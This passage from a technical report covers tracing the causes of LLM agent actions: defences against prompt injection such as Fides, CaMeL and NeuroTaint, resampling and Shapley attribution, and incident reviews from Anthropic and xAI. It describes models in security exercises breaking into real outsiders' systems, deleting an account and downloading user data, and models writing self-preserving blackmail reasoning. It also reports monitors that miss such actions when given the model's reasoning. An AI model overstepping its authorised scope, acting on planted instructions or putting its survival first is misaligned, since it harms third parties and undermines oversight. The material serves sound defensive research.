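The tool call that emails the bookkeeper is therefore untrusted, and a rule that allows only trusted calls to send email would block it. But the page stays in the conversation, so every later call in the run is untrusted too. The agent could no longer email the contact in the customer register, even if it got that address from the register and ignored the page. Any note it saved or task it wrote for another agent would also be untrusted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this kind of labelling as sound, but notes that over-tainting is common.

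The March note makes the choice harder. If the harness had labelled the March email as untrusted and stored the label with the note, Tuesday's run would have been untrusted from its first call. Without the label, a stranger's address could have come back as trusted company data.

In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), a label passes from one agent to another and blocks the second agent's action, but only if the message goes through a channel that the labelling software controls. If the first agent paraphrases the text over another channel, the label is lost.

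### Fides: hiding untrusted text in variables

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a system called Fides that stops the label from spreading so quickly. It works as follows:

1. A tool returns data with labels. If an item is less trusted than the conversation so far, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents.
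3. If the task requires someone to read the contents, the main model can send a question to a second model, which has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The main model can open a variable, but the conversation then takes on its label. The developer can limit an answer to yes or no, and may decide that an untrusted yes or no is safe enough to act on.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels of the call and its arguments against the operator's rules.

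Because each argument has its own label, the rules can be more precise. An operator might require a trusted recipient for every email but allow the body to include text from the web. In the Harlow case, this rule would block emails to an address taken from the directory page but still let the agent email the registered contact after opening the page.

Fides also labels text with who may read it. If only the supplier's staff and Harlow's registered contact were permitted to read the account file, the email to the bookkeeper would fail a check against that list, wherever the address came from. An email to Harlow's real new contact would also fail until someone updated the list.

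Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against Fides, 21 succeeded with the rules switched off and none with them on. (These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo had scored wrongly.)

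The rules also prevented the agent from finishing many tasks when there was no attack:

| Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| Fides with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

Hiding data in variables therefore recovered only a modest part of the performance lost to the rules. It reduced performance on travel tasks, because many of those tools could run on untrusted data anyway and GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's average lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 points. Both models are old, and a current one would probably handle the variables better.

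Even with a better model, the rules will interfere with some tasks, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules exist to prevent.

The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. If an agent sends one message when a secret is true and another when it is false, an observer may learn the secret even though the agent never copied it. Costa and colleagues chose not to track such indirect flows, because tracking them would mean that an agent that had read anything confidential could call almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

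### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any outside data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from a document, it calls a second model that has no tools and returns only the requested value.

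For the Harlow task, the planning model might write this:

```
contact = look_up_customer("Harlow Dental")
if contact.entry_age > 1 year:
    page    = open_page("business directory", "Harlow Dental")
    contact = ask_second_model("Find the contact's email address", page)
send_email(contact, account_file)
```

A planted instruction on the directory page could make the second model return a false address but could not add a step to the program. To guard against false values, the interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these tags against the operator's rules. For example, a rule could block sending customer files to an address from a public page.

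The interpreter's record would also help an investigator by showing that the recipient's address came from the directory page through the second model, which is much more specific than a list of five texts in the input. The record can trace only values that the program handles. If the supplier had given the March note to the planning model as trusted text, the model could have written the bookkeeper's address directly into the program.

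Two teams with rival systems have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for the team's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its rules on. These scores may be lower than a careful operator would get, because the *SecureClaw* team used an adapted version of the released code and neither team had much reason to tune a rival's system.

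Documentation may matter a lot here because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs the format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not give the format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL needed fuller descriptions to do reasonably well, and that the original evaluation also added them.

Better documentation would not help with tasks that need the forbidden flow. TypeGuard, a system with similar rules, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with its rules off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observe that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". The supplier's project file creates one of these tasks by telling the agent to look for a newer contact, which it may find only on a public page.

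The usual remedy is to let someone approve the value. For example, an employee could phone Harlow to confirm the address. *The LLMbda Calculus* uses endorsement, in which the developer's program marks certain untrusted values as acceptable. Endorsement recovered many of the lost tasks but reduced security somewhat.

CaMeL checks its rules only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long task may fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add software that checks every route through the program against the rules before the program starts. It would reject the Harlow program before the agent opened any page, because one route sends the file to an address from the directory. The planning model would then get a description of that route and could add a step to ask an employee. Because the software simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe programs.

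### NeuroTaint: following influence through meaning

Fides and CaMeL treat a possible flow as a reason to block an action. NeuroTaint, the system that Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the trace after the run and tries to work out whether untrusted text really contributed to a particular action. The operator first lists the tools that may return untrusted text and the tools whose actions matter. For each such action, NeuroTaint does the following:

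1. It builds a provenance graph and finds the untrusted texts with a path to the action. It stores labels with saved notes, so it can follow a text from one session to another.
2. It looks for a random marker that it added to the source text earlier. If the marker appears in the tool call, the model copied the text.
3. If there is no marker, it looks for shared wording. An overlap of 15% of the shorter text is normally enough.
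4. It compares meanings, using lists of numbers that represent each text. It also does this piece by piece, because one planted sentence has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.
5. If nothing matches, it gives a model the history with the source replaced by something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would still have made the call.

The last step is for text that changes a decision without appearing in the result. In one of the paper's examples, a planted search result contains an instruction to send all results to an outside address before any other step. The agent sends its research there, but the data contains none of the planted wording.

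Cai and colleagues built their own benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios. In 200 of them, untrusted text is meant to reach or influence the action. NeuroTaint identified 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. Fides identified 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

The comparison is a bit unfair to Fides, which is designed to block a risky path whether or not the text had any effect. Also, 40 of its 92 misses came from four agent frameworks on which it raised no alarms, possibly because of how it was connected to them. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark that measures only whether the agent did something unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same.

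NeuroTaint does not interfere with the run, so it does not reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. It added an average of 0.25 seconds of processing per unit of execution. However, it flags an email only after the agent has sent it. Most of its misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times or recalled from memory. Most of its false alarms came from actions that merely shared a topic with an untrusted text, or that the model could have produced from general knowledge.

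The benchmark's labels also describe what each scenario was meant to do. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of scenarios that NeuroTaint identified fell from 94% to 55%. They suggest that the stronger model stopped some attacks before the action. If so, in some of the runs counted as misses, the planted text had no effect for NeuroTaint to find.

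In the Harlow case, NeuroTaint would probably match the bookkeeper's address to both the note and the directory page. It could not determine which one the model copied, and because it had found a match, it would skip the last step. It would examine the project file only if the supplier had listed it as a source. Even the last step is a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, and its confidence score is that model's own estimate.

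### Gaps in the published work

Wang and colleagues reviewed the progress of such systems. They started from 15 works, including the W3C standard and AgentDojo, and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria. This gave them 71 works: 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints and 3 standards.

They identify three gaps. Few systems both build a detailed graph and use it for several purposes. CaMeL and Fides, for example, can block an unsafe action but do not generally record whether the evidence supported the action. No benchmark in their catalogue covers the whole chain from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and any repair. They also rarely found reports of tamper-evident traces.

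The survey states its limits. A different set of starting works could have led to a different collection, and a system missing from its tables may still exist. No independent second person checked the ratings, and there is no record of how many works were rejected. The preprints are concentrated in areas such as information-flow tracking and include the papers on Fides and NeuroTaint, so the survey advises more caution about conclusions in those areas.

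Two careful people may also draw different graphs of the same run. They might disagree about whether a page that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency, or whether an observation or an earlier plan triggered a step. A benchmark with a single correct graph would partly measure agreement between the people who drew it. Wang and colleagues suggest either accepting a set of reasonable graphs or scoring each edge separately, and reporting how far the annotators agreed in both cases.

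More detailed logs would not settle such disagreements, because recording every token would show in more detail what the model used, but still not what the action depended on. Wang and colleagues advise operators who want to know what an action depended on to log individual steps and spend the rest of the budget on being able to replay runs.

A path in the graph therefore shows only that a text could have influenced an action. A missing path can be stronger evidence, because under the W3C definition a text cannot affect a step before the step starts to use it. If the graph is complete, the investigator can rule out any text with no path to the email. For example, if the harness had left the project file out of every request that Tuesday, and no other text had carried its rule to the agent, the rule could not have sent the agent to the directory. All eight texts in the graph above have a path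 to the email, so the investigator has to test which of them made a difference.

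## Testing which text changed the action

To test whether a text changed the action, the investigator can remove it from the recorded request, run the model again and see whether the model still emails the bookkeeper. A model can respond differently to the same request, so the investigator has to compare many runs with the text and many without it.

### The effect of one segment

The effect of a segment on an action is a difference between two probabilities:

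effect = P(action with the segment) − P(action without the segment)

Resampling, which means running the model again from a point in a recorded run, gives an estimate of both. Suppose the investigator sends the recorded request for call 7 to the model 50 times, and the model emails the bookkeeper 40 times. With the project file deleted, it does so 5 times out of 50. Then

effect = 40/50 − 5/50 = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

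The 95% interval, which allows for luck in the sampling, is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 50) = 0.70 ± 0.14

or about 0.56 to 0.84. The project file had a large effect, then, even though it contains no address. With 10 runs of each kind, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

The investigator needs the 50 unchanged runs even though the trace already contains the original output. If the model had emailed the bookkeeper in only 2 of them, the original email would look like a rare outcome, and no segment could have an estimated effect above 0.04.

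xAI searched its chatbot's prompt for the responsible lines in a similar way in 2025, but an agent adds a complication, because its earlier steps may depend on the text too. By call 7, the directory page is already in the request. If the agent opened the page because of the project file, deleting the file at call 7 leaves the page in place and misses part of the file's effect. Starting from call 6 would include that part.

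*Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes how to restart a system of agents from a chosen point. The software starts the run again and answers each model or tool call before that point with the recorded result, after checking that the call matches the record. At the chosen point it makes the edit, and from there the model and tools run live. In the Harlow case, the investigator should still block `send_email`, or the test will send the account file to the bookkeeper dozens of times.

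Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, proposes a method for investigators who don't know which step to examine: resample each step of the run without editing anything. An early step may seem important only because rerunning it also reruns a later step that mattered, so Shah picks the latest step at which resampling still clearly changes the outcome. In one example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, and the method picks the agent's decision to refund, one step before the refund itself. The investigator can then test the segments that the model had at that step. Shah checked the method only on small artificial cases with known answers. The obvious alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the faulty step, but on one benchmark this was right at most about 14% of the time.

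### Texts that overlap or depend on each other

Suppose the investigator tests every combination of the March note and the directory page, which share the bookkeeper's address, and leaves the rest of the request alone:

| Texts in the request | Emails to the bookkeeper, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Note and page | 40 |
| Page only | 40 |
| Note only | 40 |
| Neither | 0 |

Deleting either the note or the page alone gives an effect of 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, while deleting both gives 0.80. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem when two agents do the same work. An attacker could benefit from this. In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a planted text instructs the model to give a certain release date for a television series, and a genuine text gives the same date. Removing the planted text changes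 almost nothing, so a test that removes one text at a time would miss it.

The simplest remedy is to search the request for every segment that contains the bookkeeper's address and delete them all at once. This measures their combined effect but not each segment's share, which investigators can calculate with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. They add the segments one at a time, note how much each one raises the probability of the action, and average the results over every possible order. Whichever of the note and the page is added first gets 0.80 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.40.

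For *n* segments, the Shapley value of segment *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [ |R|! × (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

The sum covers every set R of the other segments, |R| is the number of segments in R, and v(R) is the probability of the action when the segments in R are the only tested segments in the request.

Segments can also depend on each other. Suppose the model emails the bookkeeper in 80% of runs when it has both the project file's rule and a note with the address, and never when it has only one of them. Deleting either segment lowers the probability by 0.80, so the two effects add up to 1.60, twice the total effect. The Shapley value again gives each segment 0.40. Shah tested a similar case, in which two steps caused a failure only when both were present. Their estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45, and a third step's share was about 0. The three shares added up to 0.909, and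 the exact total was 0.91.

So a score of 0.40 for each of two texts could mean either that each text alone is enough to cause the email, in which case the engineers have to fix both, or that both are needed to cause it, in which case fixing one is enough. The investigator should report the probability for each combination of texts along with the scores.

Testing every combination soon requires a large number of runs. Five segments have 32 combinations, or 1,600 runs at 50 runs per combination, and 20 segments have more than a million combinations. In practice, software averages over a random sample of orders. *TracLLM* reduces the work further by scoring groups of texts, discarding low-scoring groups and splitting the rest until it reaches single texts. On one dataset, it found 89% of the texts an attacker had planted.

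### Cheaper estimates

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that many later papers use for comparison. It removes a random selection of texts and computes the probability of the model's original response given the rest. This takes one pass through the model, without generating a new response. After repeating this, the software fits a simple linear model to predict this probability based on which texts were present, assuming that only a few texts matter. Each text's weight in the linear model is its score. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

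Each removal takes out about half the texts, so both copies of the bookkeeper's address would be missing about a quarter of the time, and neither should score zero. But the software needs the probability that the model assigns to a given response, and some commercial services don't provide it. A smaller open model can be used to compute the scores instead. *AttriBoT* (2024) found that smaller substitutes produced scores that matched the original model's less closely.

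*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods to agents, using a small model to test each risky tool call before it runs. The test removes the user's request and each outside text one at a time, and processes these versions in a single batch to measure how much each text contributes to the call. If an outside text contributes more than the user's request, a second model cleans that text and the agent tries again. With this defense, attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark almost never succeeded.

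*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a finished run. Its software shows the model the history one step at a time and looks for the step that makes the action much more probable. It then tests each sentence in that step, once by removing it and once by keeping only that sentence.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) has the auditor first choose a question about part of an action. When an agent cancels a flight reservation, for example, the choice of action may come from the airline's policy and the reservation number from the customer's message. Small open models then estimate how sensitive the relevant part of the action is to each token in the history. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) avoids reruns by predicting from the log which events a rerun would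 show to matter.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Top-ranked sentence correct 94% of the time, against 81% for ContextCite | One pass per step, then two for each sentence in the chosen steps |
| Liu and colleagues | Correct source for 64.5% of questions, against 60.4% for the best large model | Two forward passes and one backward pass for each of three small models, plus a language model when they disagree; ContextCite used 64 passes |
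| *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* | Recall of 93% for its five top-ranked events | No reruns |

The accuracy figures don't all measure influence. Qian and colleagues used only eight runs and counted a sentence as correct if five people had all picked it as a likely cause. Liu and colleagues compared their results with annotations that people had checked, which they distinguish from finding what caused the output inside the acting model. These methods are best for choosing which texts to test by resampling.

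Resampling may be cheap enough for a single incident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an agent that investigates odd behaviour by editing the prompt 5 to 15 times and collecting 30 responses to each edit. An investigation costs about one or two dollars. In one, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Investigating a long agent run would cost more, because each rerun repeats a much longer request.

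A large effect also doesn't mean that a text's influence was improper. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, constructed 24 cases in which a user authorises an action, such as a transfer to Alice. They moved one necessary detail, such as her account number, from the user's message to a legitimate tool result. The action stayed the same, but in all 24 cases a score like CausalArmor's shifted towards what it would be in an attack. On average, it shifted further than when they changed the recipient to someone the user had not authorised.

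They also tested *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence that tries to separate tool calls justified by the user's task from those driven by outside text. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside text can legitimately change an action. If the customer register had supplied a new address for Harlow, for example, that entry would rightly have had a large effect on the email.

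### Anthropic's experiments on its own incidents

The most detailed public use of resampling in an incident investigation is in Anthropic's assessment, last updated on 10 September 2026, of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outsiders' computers. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. In these security tests, the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret text. According to each prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error made this false. No prompt listed the systems that the model was allowed to attack.

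- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It scanned nearby addresses and broke into an unrelated system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name.
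- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It then broke into another party's machine.

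Anthropic had reported the first three incidents on 30 July, and concluded then that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In the later assessment, it admits that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

To test the explanation, Anthropic edited the transcripts at points shortly before key decisions, reran the models and had another model grade their actions. It has not yet done this for the Opus 4.6 incident.

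| Transcript | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs in the tool output that the systems were real | Went ahead in about 45% of runs, much as without the edit |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% uploaded the package by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder to touch only systems named in the task | 90% stopped if it came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
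| Research model | None | 5.5% backed off within 10 turns |
| Research model | Fictitious company name in place of the real one | 0% backed off |
| Research model | Opening words for its reasoning: the situation is real | 100% backed off |
| Research model | Opening words for its reasoning: the internet is simulated | 0% backed off |
| Research model | Permission to end an impossible task without penalty | 100% gave up within four turns of losing the target |
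| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% interacted with the real company's site |
| Opus 4.7 | A domain record showing a business several years old | 67% did |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site forbidding access | 23% did, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% did |

The result for Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. When signs of a real system appeared just before the model committed to its plan, its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. If the plan had depended on the model believing it was in a simulation, the model should have gone ahead much less often, but it didn't. Only an explicit statement that the host was real stopped the upload.

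Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of that made little difference. Its behaviour depended on whether it concluded that it had permission. A clear list of permitted systems should therefore help with Opus 4.7, while the research model also needed a way to abandon a task it could not complete.

The reminder shows how much an instruction's position can matter. When no turns separated the reminder from the decision, 90% of runs stopped. The share fell to 55% with one turn between them, 45% with two and 40% with three. The request contained the same reminder every time, so recording only that it was present would not have distinguished these cases.

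The fairer baseline for the research model's 100% is 14%, the share of runs that backed off when Anthropic gave the model's reasoning a neutral opening. With the unedited transcript, 5.5% backed off, so inserting almost any text might have changed the rate a little. The statement that the situation was real still had a very large effect.

Most of these edits add text, so they show what might have stopped the models but not how much each text already in the prompt contributed. The assessment reports no reruns without the false statement about internet access, so that statement's effect remains unknown.

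In another test, Anthropic removed the preceding history and showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 incident to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. With the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% for the period when it was considering the question. The history had evidently changed how the models interpreted the evidence. Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and jumped to about 40% after the second, so the summaries may have affected the answers too.

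Anthropic then gave the same transcripts to newer models and sampled their next turn. On the Mythos 5 transcript, Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, and Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. But on the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. These models were continuing another model's work, so the results may not reflect what they would do in their own runs. In full simulations started from scratch, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

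### Limits of reruns

An edit can fail because it looks out of place. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had little effect on average when they were handwritten or came from other models. When the researchers resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the meaning they wanted, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence the blackmail stopped completely. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that its content doesn't matter. The same could be true of the signs of realism that Anthropic added for Mythos 5, and the company acknowledges that its insertions and simulated tool results can't fully reproduce the original environment.

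Deleting a text may not remove its influence. If the Harlow agent had written "the register is old, so I need a newer contact" in its reasoning at call 6, it could still act on the project file's rule after the file was deleted. Kim and colleagues found this problem with planted instructions, so their software also blanks out the reasoning that follows a suspicious text. Macar and colleagues observed that a model may write a removed idea again later, so they keep resampling until the idea no longer reappears.

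With a commercial model, the investigator may be unable to edit the text that needs testing. Codex receives the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form, so an operator could leave out a whole reasoning item but not one sentence within it. Every run also includes the provider's system message, which the operator cannot remove. If a sentence in that message was the main cause of the action, removing any other text might appear to have no effect.

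Reruns also depend on having the same model and settings. Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable token, the output can change with how the provider groups requests for processing. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), one small model departed from its original run in 90 to 96% of reruns at temperature 0 with the same input. With another model on different serving software, half the reruns never diverged. But all 359 unchanged reruns in the study succeeded or failed as the original runs had. An investigator should therefore compare actions instead of exact wording, and do the unchanged and edited runs in the same period. If the provider has retired the model, a rerun on a substitute shows only what the substitute would do, and Anthropic's replays show how far two models can differ on the same transcript.

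### The model's own account

An agent's reasoning, or its answer when asked why it acted, often leaves out the real cause, though checking either takes much less compute than hundreds of reruns. In a common test, researchers add a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is B" to a question and check whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models mention such hints less than 20% of the time when they rely on them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review from November, describes biased prompts leading models to wrong answers, which the models then justify in detail.

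Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave growing portions of it to a model that had not received the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portions grew, usually without a sudden jump at any sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as whether to go back and reconsider, so someone reading the reasoning would probably not find a single point where the hint took effect.

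A reason that a model writes down may have had almost no effect on its action. In the blackmail tests, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Removing these sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while removing sentences that set out the plan had a larger effect.

The reasoning can also look responsible while leading the model away from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts. On one group of sources, 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning traces contained an argument that the source was misinformation before the model departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by departing from the source without mentioning it.

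Answers to direct questions depend heavily on the wording. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, the model answered yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it was not authorised. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note.

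Models may have no special knowledge of what causes their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and found that a different model with the same training predicted those changes just as well. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't improve another model's predictions. Anthropic used similar tools to study its incidents and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but considers the results inconclusive.

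Even so, Anthropic trusts the models' reasoning and answers, which researchers have the most experience interpreting, more than its resampling results. The reasoning and answers are useful for deciding which texts to test, but an investigator or a monitoring system may accept them as the explanation. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

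## Incidents caused by operators' own instructions

The text that causes an incident can also come from the operator. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, twice posted offensive or bizarre replies because of instructions in xAI's systems. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three of its own changes. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' explanations, because outsiders had access to at most part of the record.

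### A prompt change that bypassed review

Grok answers posts on X, Musk's social network, when users tag it. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. In a statement late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt. It said the change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

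The statement did not identify who made the change. Arab News (2025) attributes it to an employee. Gold reports in CNN's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI later blamed a "rogue employee".

Users noticed the fault first. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about South Africa. A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. Similar answers to unrelated questions were reasonable evidence that every request contained the same instruction, but they could not show who had written it. When CNBC asked Grok whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, it answered no.

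The precise time suggests that xAI had some log of changes to the prompt. But its statement described the new instruction without quoting it, so outsiders can't tell whether whoever wrote it wanted the response in every conversation. Golbeck suspected that a mistake made the response appear far more often than intended.

xAI said that the change had circumvented its review process. It promised extra checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. The problem was not new. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin had blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change. A rule that requires review does little if the release process accepts a prompt that nobody has reviewed.

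### Old instructions in new code

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. xAI said it updated code upstream of the bot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the update unexpectedly brought in deprecated instructions. xAI noticed the replies the next morning and suspended the bot later that day. The update was live for 16 hours.

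xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, including ablations, or reruns with pieces of the text removed. The company blamed three instructions to Grok: not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever users had already written in the thread, including hate speech. The offensive replies therefore depended on the users' posts as well as the company's instructions. In a friendly thread, an instruction to match the tone would probably have produced a friendly reply, so a test with ordinary posts could have missed the problem.

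xAI gave no figures for these experiments. Its explanation does not show how often Grok produced such replies with and without each line, or whether one line was enough to cause them. The repair did not depend on the answer, because xAI removed the old code. It also did not say who had written the old instructions or why the code still contained them.

Outsiders had suspected different lines. xAI was publishing its prompts by then, and a recent version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that users blamed the new prompt for a shift to the right in Grok's answers. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Willison,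 a software developer who follows system prompts closely, guessed that these published lines had caused the problem. He added a correction after xAI released its explanation, which blamed lines that were not in the published prompts.

The published line may still have contributed. xAI removed it on 8 July, which suggests that the company suspected it at first. A week later, xAI brought back a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. So xAI probably no longer considered the line dangerous by itself, but it has not reported how the line affected Grok's answers when combined with the old instructions.

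The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, because similar changes would not push other models into such replies. The objection is fair, since an ablation can identify the lines that triggered the behaviour in a particular model but can't explain why that model's training made it so easy to trigger.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the Claude Code case, the company reported a measured effect for one of its instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

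| Change | Live in 2026 | Models affected | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Loss of earlier reasoning from some sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

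Only the last change was to an instruction. Reasoning effort is a setting that Claude Code sends with the request, so comparing the February and March prompts would not have revealed that it had changed. Anthropic had announced that change within the program, but most users kept the new default.

The changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its evaluations and its staff's own use of the program did not initially reproduce the problems.

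The loss of reasoning came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls. After an hour without activity, the provider's cache no longer holds the conversation, and processing it again is slow and expensive. Anthropic therefore decided to clear the old reasoning once when the user resumed such a session. The bug worked like this:

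1. A session was idle for more than an hour.
2. The next request told the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning.
3. Every later request in the session repeated that setting, so the model kept losing its earlier reasoning.
4. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the message started a new turn, and the model lost the reasoning from its current work too.

As the agent continued, it retained less and less of the reasoning behind its actions. If the Harlow agent had opened the directory page, judged it too old to trust and then lost that reasoning, it would still have had the address but no record that it might be out of date.

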